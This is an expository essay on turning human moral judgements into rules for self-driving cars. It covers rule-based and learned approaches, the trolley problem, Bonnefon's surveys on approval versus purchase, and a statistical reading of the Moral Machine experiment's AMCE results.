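# Turning human moral judgements into rules for autonomous systems

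## Machine ethics and the steps from a moral answer to a machine rule

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in morally acceptable ways. Its best-known problem is what a self-driving car should do when every action open to it will probably injure or kill someone. Researchers have put versions of this question to the public. For example, a respondent might read about a car with failed brakes and answer that it should hit an old man rather than a child.

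A respondent's answer about whether a self-driving car should spare one child or one old man gives an engineer little to build from. The car's sensors may tell a pedestrian from a cyclist, but they do not detect age directly, so somebody has to define "child" and decide how certain the classification must be before the car acts on it. The answer does not cover one child against two old men, or a child with a 30% chance of dying against an old man with a 90% chance, and almost all of a car's decisions involve chances of that kind. The next respondent may give the opposite answer, and then somebody has to combine the two. It is also unclear whether a respondent meant a moral verdict or just a wish, and who has the authority to turn either one into an instruction for a machine that will drive among people who were not consulted.

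### Three routes to a well-behaved machine

Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, distinguish the field from computer ethics, which has mostly dealt with how people use machines. Machine ethics deals with how machines behave toward people, and perhaps toward other machines. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that weak versions of the idea call a machine ethical when it cannot even reflect, while strong versions, in which machines are responsible moral agents, may describe nothing that exists. This objection matters less for cars, because a machine can carry passengers safely without having moral views, as an aircraft autopilot does.

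Researchers usually sort the methods into top-down (people write the rules in advance), bottom-up (the machine learns from examples) and hybrid (a mix of both). Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed this scheme in 2005. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, applied it to 48 machines from the research literature. Most were top-down, and a little under a quarter were hybrids. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, still found the scheme repeatedly in their review of 172 papers on making AI systems act in line with human values.

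nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars, took the top-down route. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method. A rule is a formula that gives every possible outcome a number: zero if the outcome complies, and a higher number the worse it breaks the rule. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the number can be the time that the car spends above 45. For collisions with people it can be the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies, so that a car which cannot avoid a crash at least slows down as much as possible.

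The engineers then rank the rules. "Do not collide" ranks above "do not cross a double line", so the car may cross the line to get round an obstacle. If another vehicle is coming the other way, the car will crash whether it crosses the line or stays in its lane. One of the example rankings gives more weight to avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault, so under that ranking the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The kinetic-energy rule does not consider who is hit, so the child and the old man count equally. Censi and colleagues caution that their examples simplify the rules in use and may not match the company's products.

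*Watch This* (2016) used demonstrations of expert driving to train a system by inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers the goals that would explain a behaviour. On a year of driving data, the learned system clearly outperformed the planning formula that engineers had written by hand for the same research vehicles. It also kept working when the sensors were out of calibration, which made the hand-written formula fail completely. These results are good evidence for learning as a way to get through city streets, but hardly evidence about crashes with two possible victims, because ordinary driving contains almost none.

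*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) also takes up an old philosophical objection to learning, that a machine ought not to do something merely because people do it. The objection is sound, but it does not show that writing rules in advance is better. People who write rules must decide which ones to use, and Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, points out that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to take them from.

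Anderson and Anderson built a hybrid system to decide whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. They took three duties from medical ethics (respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm, do good) and scored both actions on each duty from −2 to +2. The duties alone give no answer when they conflict, so a program learned a rule from cases with known answers. It was given four of the 18 possible cases, and its rule was right on the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should challenge the refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. A prototype called EthEl then used the rule to decide when to remind elderly patients to take their medicine and when to alert an overseer.

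The result is neat, but the problem was very small. The "right" answers came from a published discussion of similar cases, and the researchers assumed that ethicists agree on them. In the hybrid that Dargasz describes, a simulated delivery robot does not help a drowning person until a "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to help. The robot then adds that reason to its rules. The judge in her prototype was a small rule-based program, and deciding who should fill that role in real life is a separate, harder problem.

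### The trolley problem

The choice between the child and the old man derives from a thought experiment that the British philosopher Philippa Foot published in 1967. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one on the second. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both choices sacrifice one person to save five, yet steering seems acceptable and framing does not, and Foot wanted a principle that explains why. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the puzzle in a 1976 article, calling it the trolley problem, and philosophers have added variants since. In the most famous one, a bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the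 man.

The trolley problem is easy to apply to cars because it already involves a vehicle, two paths and no time to stop. Software also changes the moral position of whoever decides. A driver who swerves in panic follows no policy, whereas a programmer decides months ahead, and the same code runs in every car of the fleet. Censi and colleagues, writing as engineers, call such cases "not idle philosophical speculations, but something to solve in a split second". By the time they wrote, the online Moral Machine experiment had put such cases to millions of people.

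There are several objections to applying the trolley problem to autonomous cars. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that runaway trolleys are exceedingly rare in ordinary life, and many automotive engineers reply that a car should drive slowly enough, and far enough from the vehicle ahead, never to face the dilemma. Both points are fair, but the software will still do something in the rare case, whether or not anyone chose it. A bigger difficulty is that the trolley problem has two tracks and certain deaths, while a car has many possible paths, all with uncertain outcomes. Foot also used people's reactions as evidence in a search for a principle. Designing a machine from survey answers is a much bolder use of them, because the reactions themselves become what the machine is built to follow.

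### Judgements and preferences

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible. A preference is what the person would choose or want. The two differ when people have something at stake. In surveys, about 90% of respondents sacrifice one person to save five, but they are much less willing when the one is a relative or partner. Presumably few of them think everybody should value that relative above five strangers. The form of the question also matters, because a survey with only two buttons cannot record the clear moral judgement that the car may permissibly hit either person.

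A stated preference is what people say they would choose in a described situation, and a revealed preference is what their behaviour shows. In 2017 Michael Stevens, who makes the YouTube series Vsauce, placed people alone in what they believed was a railway switching station and showed them supposedly live footage of a train heading for five workers. They could pull a lever to divert it toward one worker instead, but five of the seven participants did not. Seven people are too few to prove much, but the gap between the two in seven who diverted the train and the 90% who say in surveys that they would is a reason not to treat survey answers as predictions of conduct.

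Observed behaviour is not necessarily a better guide than survey answers. A system that learns from revealed preferences, such as the one in *Watch This*, can learn to speed if the drivers in its data habitually speed. A survey at least gives people a moment to think about what they would endorse.

### How a driving system picks a path

In its account of a 2025 talk, AI Engineer, a conference organiser, divides the work of a driving system into perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses raw sensor signals to identify what is in the scene, such as a cyclist or a red light. Prediction estimates how the scene will change. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, describes scenes with hundreds of objects and says its software predicts many possible paths for each one. Planning then determines what the car does.

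*Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) describes the layers within planning. One layer picks the route. Another picks the manoeuvre, such as stopping at the line before a junction, watching the other road users and going when the car's turn comes. Motion planning turns the manoeuvre into an exact path, usually by generating many candidate paths, scoring each with a formula called a cost function, and taking the path with the lowest score. *Learning from Naturalistic Driving Data for Human-like Autonomous Highway Driving* (2020) says that a cost function "encodes a system's preference".

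Here is an invented example with three terms:

cost = 1000 × (chance of injuring someone) + 5 × (seconds across the lane line) + 1 × (harshness of braking)

Path A stays in the lane and brakes hard, with a 1% chance of injury and a harshness of 4. Its cost is 10 + 0 + 4 = 14. Path B drifts over the line for 1.5 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of injury and a harshness of 1. Its cost is 2 + 7.5 + 1 = 10.5, so the car takes B. If the weight on the lane line doubles from 5 to 10, B's cost rises to 18 and the car takes A, which is five times as likely to hurt someone. Changing one weight made the car put lane discipline ahead of safety, though nobody wrote a rule saying it should. nuTonomy's ranked rules can prevent this by putting injury at the top, so that the car never accepts a higher risk of injury in exchange for tidier driving. However, a strict ranking will also accept an enormous detour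 to avoid a tiny risk.

Choosing the weights is a frequent challenge in motion planning, according to *Analysis of a Modular Autonomous Driving Architecture* (2024), which covers the top entry in a driving-simulator contest. The team behind that entry learned the weights from examples.

The division into parts is also becoming less clear. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts one large trained model at the centre of both its driver and its simulator. Waymo (2026) adds that a vision-language model, which interprets images with the help of language, gives hints in rare situations but is too slow for real-time control, so a faster part handles the immediate driving. That faster part would presumably handle an emergency lasting half a second. As trained models do more of the driving, it gets harder to find a place where anyone could write down a preference for the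 child.

### Six steps from answer to rule

Getting from the respondent's answer to a rule that cars must follow takes six steps.

| Step | With the child and the old man | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask people | Respondents say whom the car should spare | The question shuts out answers that people would have given, or the wrong people answer |
| 2. Model each person's answers | Each respondent gets a set of weights for age, number of victims and so on | The weights fit the answers but miss the reasons, and fail on new cases |
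| 3. Aggregate | A voting or averaging method turns many sets of weights into one ranking | The choice of method, more than people's views, settles the result |
| 4. Write a specification | Engineers state the ranking in quantities that a car can measure or estimate | The terms are too vague to build to, or no sensor can supply them |
| 5. Test the system | Testers check what the car does in simulation and on the road | Nobody agrees on what a correct result would be |
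| 6. Make the rule binding | A regulator or legislature requires it | The rule lacks authority or clashes with existing law |

Real projects skip or merge steps. nuTonomy's engineers began at step four. *Watch This* surveyed no one and derived a cost function directly from behaviour. Anderson and Anderson relied on ethicists instead of the public and stopped at a prototype.

The fourth step gets less attention than it deserves. McKinlay and colleagues observe that there are hundreds of guidelines for AI, and that most state values so generally that developers have to interpret them and will do so differently. "Minimise harm" is one such guideline, whereas "Minimise the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies" is a specification. Because the specification is exact, people can disagree with it. For example, they can object that it doesn't account for how the same blow may kill a frail person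 and bruise a fit one.

Testing needs a standard of correctness, and Tolmeijer and colleagues find problems with every obvious candidate. Public opinion is split on many questions, and even when people agree they can be badly wrong, as they were for centuries about slavery. Experts in ethics disagree among themselves. The law doesn't cover most everyday morality, including most lying. Rules that people write in advance have an advantage in testing. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that engineers can check them with long-established methods for verifying programs, while checks on purely learned systems yield only probabilities that rest on strong assumptions. But even a mathematical proof shows only that the machine meets its specification, which may itself rank the wrong thing first.

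Companies meanwhile need a way to decide when a car is ready. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it puts major changes on the road, and a governance structure for the decision. A company can adopt such criteria for itself, but it cannot bind its competitors to them or speak for pedestrians. Censi and colleagues wanted the priorities between conflicting rules to come, "ideally", from nationwide regulation after public debate. Where no such regulation exists, developers decide which rules take priority.

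## Surveys on self-driving cars: what people approve and what they would buy

A developer with no regulation to follow can at least survey the public. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot*, an annotated edition of the paper, gives the total as 1,928 participants. All lived in the United States and earned 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may not represent the country.

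### The six surveys

In Study 1, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought the sacrifice more moral. They also rated how a car ought to behave, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and how they expected real cars to behave. The median was 85 for how a car ought to behave and 70 for what they expected. Griffin (2016), in *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says*, attributes the 76% to the participants in general, but it comes from these 182 people.

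Study 2 had 451 respondents and varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives saved and was strong at five or more.

Study 3 asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, either alone or with a co-worker or family member. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which puts the questions to language models instead of people, adapts the scenario. In its version, the reader is crossing a bridge with a family member when 20 pedestrians appear ahead, and the car can either run them over or break through a barrier into the river. In Study 3, approval of sacrificing the passengers was lower with a family member on board, but the average was still above the midpoint of the scale, probably between 54 and 66.

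The same people then said how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 19 out of 100 for the car that would sacrifice them and their relative. Even the car that would protect them had a median of only 50.

In Study 4, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, according to how moral each algorithm was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for likelihood of buying. An algorithm that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten scored well on all three measures. The respondents therefore accepted cars that kill one person to save ten, but were less willing to buy one if they would be the person killed.

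The last two surveys were about the law. Study 5 asked 376 people about a human driver or an algorithm that could sacrifice the car's occupant to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral for the driver and the algorithm, with a median of 70. They were more willing to have the law require it of algorithms than of human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint in every version. Study 6 asked 393 people how likely they would be to consider buying a self-driving car. The median was 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties and 59 if it did not. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that this gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a public debate and may not last.

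### A social dilemma

Bonnefon and colleagues interpret the answers as a social dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, although everyone would be better off if nobody did. In an invented example, everyone in a country owns a car, rides in it alone and also walks. Each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of a crash in which it must kill either its passenger or five pedestrians. The table gives one buyer's yearly chance of dying in such a crash, in millionths.

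| | Everyone else's car sacrifices its passenger | Everyone else's car protects its passenger |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's car sacrifices its passenger | 1 | 6 |
| The buyer's car protects its passenger | 0 | 5 |

The protective car lowers its buyer's risk by 1, whatever others drive. But if everyone buys one, everyone's risk is 5 when it could have been 1. Griffin reports that Bonnefon, speaking to the press, compared this to taxes, which are great if everybody pays them and not bad if everybody except oneself does.

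The usual remedy for free-riding is a law that binds everyone. In the table, such a law moves every buyer from 5 to 1, so even a completely selfish buyer should vote for it. Most respondents did not want it, so free-riding cannot be the whole explanation. They may not have trusted the government with this decision. They may also have considered the sacrifice admirable but not a duty, as many people think of donating a kidney to a stranger. Study 1 asked which action was more moral, and a person can answer "the sacrifice" without believing the other action is wrong.

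### Could the law cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues also argue that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents. If it puts people off buying self-driving cars, they will keep driving themselves and cause crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided.

In an invented example, human drivers kill 10,000 people a year in a country, and self-driving cars would kill 1,000. A law that makes the cars minimise deaths in dilemmas would save 40 of those 1,000, or 800 people over 20 years. But each year's delay in switching to self-driving cars would cause 9,000 more deaths, so a delay of 33 days would cancel out the 20 years of benefit.

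The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on several premises:

- Self-driving cars must be much safer than human drivers. The paper's figure of up to 90% fewer accidents comes from a 2014 article in *McKinsey Quarterly*. If the cars prevented only 10% of deaths in the example, the law could delay them by more than nine months before it did net harm.
- Dilemmas must be rare, or the law would save many more people.
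- Buyers must care about the dilemmas anyway. This fits awkwardly with the previous premise, because they would be turning down a large gain in safety over a tiny risk. Bonnefon and colleagues expect exactly this, since such cases are emotionally vivid. But their survey had just described the respondent's own death, and a car showroom would hardly do the same.
- People must buy the cars. A passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't choose its software, so the law would delay taxis only if it kept passengers away.
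- What people say about buying must predict what they do.

Some researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the argument. *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study with autonomous-vehicle experts, reports their view that manufacturers should program cars to put occupants first, because people would then buy more of the cars and fewer people would die on the roads. This conclusion depends on all the same premises as the original argument.

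### Do the answers predict conduct?

Researchers cannot stage a fatal crash, so they have looked for milder choices with real consequences. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that a very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine gave no shock, but the students did not know that. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

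Among students who faced live mice, 16% left the shock on the five mice, compared with 34% of those who imagined the choice. People were more willing to redirect the harm when the choice was real, the opposite of what Michael Stevens's small railway experiment suggested. The two experiments are hard to compare, but together they give designers no simple correction to apply to survey answers, such as "people are more passive in real life".

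The students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas beforehand. These ratings predicted the imagined choice about the mice but did not significantly predict the real one, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". This conclusion was too strong because, as Evans and Brandt pointed out, the two correlations did not differ significantly from each other. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, conceded this and added that their sample was much too small for that comparison. Another weakness is that, on average, the students thought it slightly more likely than not that no shock would come, though the results stayed the same when the researchers took this scepticism into account.

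A later experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people as the victims. Its 794 participants chose whether two people or a third person would receive a painful electric shock, and this time the shocks were real. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted the choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". When the participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. This matters for a fleet of cars, because a survey about a single crash doesn't let respondents say that harm should be shared among different people over many crashes.

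Virtual reality comes closer to driving, though nobody gets hurt. *Virtual Morality* (2016) is one of the studies that Bostyn and colleagues cite as finding people more willing to sacrifice one for many in virtual reality than on paper, a difference in the same direction as with the mice. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) fitted "value-of-life" models to choices made in simulated traffic. These models give each possible victim a number and predict that the driver will usually spare the one with the higher number. Sütfeld and colleagues argued that because moral judgement depends so much on context, a car's ethics should match the decisions people make in the same context. The philosopher Keeling (2017) objected to this argument in a commentary, and Sütfeld and colleagues (2018) replied that they had examined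 whether the method was feasible.

A problem with the context argument is that a person's reaction in a simulated emergency may be closer to a reflex than to a preference.

### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, measured how decision time and the respondent's point of view affect moral choices. Their pictures, adapted from the Moral Machine, the online experiment by Bonnefon's group, showed a car that had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. In their first study they analysed answers from 609 US residents. People who imagined being the passenger sacrificed the pedestrian in 32.4% of their answers, compared with 22.8% for those who imagined being the pedestrian and 30.7% for observers. Time had a larger effect, with 21.5% sacrificing the pedestrian when given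 five seconds to decide and 36.5% when given 30 seconds.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Study 2 of Bonnefon and colleagues, where only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger for one pedestrian. In the survey by Frank and colleagues, about two-thirds of respondents chose to sacrifice the passenger, even when they imagined being that passenger. Frank and colleagues checked whether people simply preferred the car to change course. They redrew the picture so that the passenger would die if the car went straight on, and the answers did not change significantly. The remaining possible explanations are differences in wording, illustrations and recruitment. None of these is a moral reason, yet in a one-against-one crash, a rule based on Bonnefon and colleagues' results would protect the passenger, while a rule based on Frank and colleagues' results would protect the pedestrian.

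Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, also varied the number of lives at stake. In four experiments in Germany with a total of 1,390 people, respondents favoured whichever side they imagined being on, and this bias did not disappear even at ten lives against one. The bias was limited, however, since most respondents who imagined being passengers would sacrifice themselves to save two or more pedestrians.

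Respondents may have answered as they did to look good, so a fifth experiment used the Crosswise Model, a method for asking embarrassing questions. Respondents see two statements, such as "I have driven under the influence of alcohol" and "I was born in November or December". They say only whether they agree with "both or neither" or with "exactly one". This hides what each person has admitted, but researchers can still estimate the share for the group. To use invented numbers, if a sixth of people were born in those months and 40% choose "both or neither", then 65% have driven under the influence. With this protection, people were just as willing to sacrifice themselves. This is decent evidence that the moral answers are sincere, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay for such a car.

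Later surveys also found a gap between what people approve and what they would buy. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, surveyed 460 people in China and found that their answers about designing cars differed significantly from their answers about buying them. In a 2023 study by Joo and Kim, summarised in *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), respondents rated cars that minimise total harm as more ethical but were more willing to use, and pay extra for, cars that protect their passengers.

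Martin and colleagues, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, challenge the gap between what people approve and what they would buy. They argue that a survey can measure utilitarian preferences (preferences for the least total harm) when respondents have an even chance of being the passenger or the pedestrian. This is a fairer test of a rule for everyone, since most people are both at different times, but nobody buys a car this way. *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models* (2026) describes a newer project in which respondents are always the passenger, with three pedestrians ahead. Some have at most seven seconds to answer, and others must wait at least a minute.

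### Citizen or buyer?

One person can give both of Bonnefon's answers without contradiction. In the invented table, someone who prefers a risk of 1 to a risk of 5 wants every car to minimise deaths. When choosing only their own car, the same person prefers a risk of 0 to 1 and a risk of 5 to 6. They compare rules for everybody as a citizen, but as a buyer they compare products while everyone else's car stays the same.

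What people approve of as citizens is a better basis for a rule that applies to everyone than what they would buy, because pedestrians have no part in the sale of the car that may hit them. But designers cannot ignore buyers, since a car that nobody buys protects no pedestrians. Respondents' views as citizens were also mixed. They said it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, but most did not want the law to require this. A designer who wants to implement "what people prefer" must first decide whether to use the answers people gave as citizens or as buyers.

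## The Moral Machine experiment and what its numbers measure

The Moral Machine was a website that opened in June 2016. It showed visitors dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Visitors answered by clicking on one of two pictures, each showing an outcome in which somebody died. They were not asked what they would buy or which laws they wanted. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that about 2.3 million people made 39.61 million decisions, from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. The researchers included Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who ran the earlier surveys on self-driving cars. Other researchers have since trained a voting algorithm on the answers and put the same dilemmas to language models.

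### How the dilemmas worked

A session had 13 dilemmas. In each one, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The 20 possible characters included a boy, an elderly woman, a pregnant woman, an athlete, a homeless person, a criminal, a doctor, a dog and a cat.

Twelve of the dilemmas tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The software built an age dilemma by pairing each character with an older or younger counterpart of the same sex, so the two groups were the same size and had the same mix of sexes. In a number dilemma, one group contained the same characters as the other, plus extra members. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random.

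The dilemmas also varied in which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing on green, on red or at a crossing with no signal. About 26 million different crashes were possible, not counting those in the random dilemma.

In one Moral Machine dilemma, three elderly people are crossing on a red light. The car can stay on course and kill them, or swerve and kill its passengers, who are a man, a woman and a boy. We can't tell from one answer whether a respondent who saves the passengers is favouring the young, punishing jaywalkers, siding with passengers or preferring that the car stay on course. But in other age dilemmas, the elderly people are the passengers, have a green light, or are safe unless the car swerves. Over millions of answers, these other attributes balance out, leaving the effect of age. Surveys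 built this way are called conjoint experiments.

Testing nine attributes at once takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect, so the researchers made the website a kind of game. At the end of a session, visitors saw which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with other people's, and they could share the result with friends.

### What 0.49 means

Awad and colleagues report each attribute's effect as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the probability of being spared when one attribute changes and the others vary as designed. For age:

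AMCE = average of [P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)]

Averaged over all respondents and all combinations of the other attributes, the probability of sparing the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability of sparing the older group. Respondents had to spare exactly one group in each age dilemma, so the two probabilities add up to 1 and must be 0.745 and 0.255. Respondents therefore spared the younger group in about three out of four age dilemmas.

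Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement that the comparison between younger and older characters could pair a child with an adult, an adult with an elderly person, or a child with an elderly person. The 0.49 combines all three pairings, so it does not measure how much people favour children.

An AMCE is a difference in probability, which is easy to mistake for a relative risk. With an AMCE of 0.49, the old died in 74.5% of the dilemmas and the young in 25.5%, so the old were almost three times as likely to die, not 49% more likely. Inside Science, a news service, made this kind of mistake in its report on the experiment. It also reversed the result on jaywalking, telling readers that people who obeyed the signals were more likely to die.

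The three strongest effects were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effects for sparing pedestrians who crossed legally and people of higher status were in the middle. For status, the main analysis used only dilemmas with executives and homeless people. The effects for sparing fit people, women and pedestrians (as opposed to passengers) were weaker. The weakest effect was the preference for letting the car stay on course, at 0.06 (53% of choices against 47%).

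These results varied little with who was answering. Almost 493,000 visitors filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these six traits reversed a preference. For instance, men and women both tended to spare women, though women did so more strongly.

The researchers also ranked the individual characters. A girl's probability of being spared was 0.15 higher than that of an adult man or woman. This figure is much smaller than 0.49 because the ranking uses the completely random dilemmas, in which a lone girl might be up against five adults. Many respondents will save the five whoever the one is, so age has less effect on the result.

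Criminals came just below dogs in this ranking. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* quotes Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, who gave this as an example of the public suggesting "unethical actions". But the ranking reflects how often people spared each character on average, across dilemmas involving many kinds of other characters, so it does not show that most people would run over the criminal if they had to choose between one criminal and one dog.

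### Countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each. They then grouped the countries by repeatedly merging the most similar ones, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The same clusters appeared among visitors who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation does not explain them.

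The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, and the same was true of the preference for sparing people of high status. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. Respondents in all three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and lawful over unlawful pedestrians, to about the same extent.

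"Weaker" here means weaker than in other countries. The clustering used standardised scores, which measure how far each country is from the average. To use invented numbers, if the average AMCE for age is 0.49 and countries typically differ from it by 0.05, a country at 0.39 gets a score of −2. Its respondents still spared the younger group in about 70% of age dilemmas, even though the country looks like an extreme case on the chart. Countries disagree mostly about degree, but a manufacturer reading the charts could easily conclude that a third of the world wants the opposite of another third.

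The national results also correlate with conditions in each country. The table gives Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings of the same countries. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Where a country has more … | respondents more strongly spare … | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | the larger group | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | the young | 0.43 | 87 |
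| Economic inequality | people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Income per person | pedestrians crossing legally | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | pedestrians crossing legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Health and survival of women relative to men | women | 0.29 | 104 |

These are moderate correlations. Awad and colleagues suggest, for example, that people who live with weak institutions often see rules broken and so judge jaywalkers more leniently. That is plausible, but they say they are not trying to establish causes. Visitors to a website about self-driving cars that was first launched in English may also be a more unusual group in a poor country than in a rich one, which could produce some of the pattern by itself.

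Some of the national figures are also imprecise. The smallest sample had 101 people. If each completed one session, they gave about 200 answers on age, and the margin of error on the country's AMCE would be at least ±0.12. Such an estimate is precise enough to show that respondents favour the young, but not to rank the country against its neighbours.

### An average is not a headcount

An AMCE can be positive even when most people hold the opposite preference, so an AMCE of 0.49 for sparing the young does not mean that 49% of people, or 74.5%, prefer to spare them.

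A simpler, hypothetical experiment has two attributes, age and number. There are four possible groups: one young person, two young people, one old person and two old people. The software draws both groups in each dilemma at random from these four, so they can be identical, in which case the respondent tosses a coin. There are five respondents. Two always spare the young over the old, and spare the larger group when the ages are the same. The other three always spare the larger group, and spare the old when the numbers are equal.

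The table shows how many of its four possible contests each group wins, counting a coin toss as half a win.

| Group | If the respondent puts youth first | If the respondent puts number first |
|---|---|---|
| Two young | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| One young | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Two old | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| One old | 0.5 | 1.5 |

For a respondent who puts youth first, the young groups win 6 of 8 contests and the old groups win 2 of 8, so the AMCE for youth is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. For a respondent who puts number first, the young groups win 3 of 8 and the old groups win 5 of 8, so the AMCE is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25. The average over all five respondents is (2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.25) / 5 = +0.05.

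The experiment therefore reports a slight preference for the young. Yet if the car must hit either one young person or one old person, three of the five respondents would spare the old one. The two who favour the young have more influence on the average because they choose by age whenever the ages differ, while the other three use age only to break ties.

In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) criticise political scientists for often treating average marginal component effects (AMCEs) from election experiments as evidence of what the majority wants. Imai's conference slides, *Discussion* (2020), reproduce their example. Three of five voters care mainly about party but prefer a man to a woman of the same party. The other two care mainly about gender and prefer women. The AMCE for being male is −1/15, so men appear to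 be at a disadvantage even though most voters prefer them.

Four other political scientists, Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, defend the AMCE in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. They show that it corresponds to a form of the Borda rule, a voting method in which each voter gives an option more points the higher they rank it. The wins in the table above are such points. On their interpretation, a party can learn from an AMCE how much a candidate's gender changes the average share of the vote. Imai concludes that the two sides agree on the mathematics and disagree only about which quantity is useful.

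A candidate faces the whole electorate with all of his or her attributes at once, so an average vote share is useful to know. A rule for a car has to apply to a particular crash. If the choice is between one young person and one old person, the engineer needs to know how people answer that question, and in the example the AMCE gives the wrong answer.

The Moral Machine is much less prone to this problem than the example, because its two groups always differed on the attribute under test and its age dilemmas always had equal numbers in each group. If the five imaginary respondents saw only questions like these, the two who put youth first would each have an AMCE of +1 and the other three would each have −1. The average would be −0.2, which has the right sign.

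The problem remains because the signal, the car's direction and the position of the passengers still varied in the age dilemmas. Awad and colleagues mention that visitors might adopt the rule "let the car always go onward". Somebody who follows it will spare the young half the time, so their AMCE for age is zero whatever they think about age.

An average of 0.49 in favour of the young could in principle hide a majority who lean toward the old. Suppose everybody answered the same number of age dilemmas. A person who always spares the young contributes 1 to the average, and a person who leans toward the old contributes less than 0, so at least 49% of people must lean toward the young to bring the average up to 0.49. For a majority to lean toward the old, nearly half of all respondents would have to spare the young every time and almost everyone else would have to be nearly indifferent. That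 is very unlikely, so most respondents very probably lean toward the young.

We can learn almost nothing about the small effects from the same reasoning. An AMCE of 0.06 for staying on course could come from 53% of people who always want the car to stay and 47% who always want it to swerve, or from 6% who always want it to stay and 94% who don't care. In the first case, any rule would anger about half the public, but in the second, hardly anyone would mind a car that stays in its lane.

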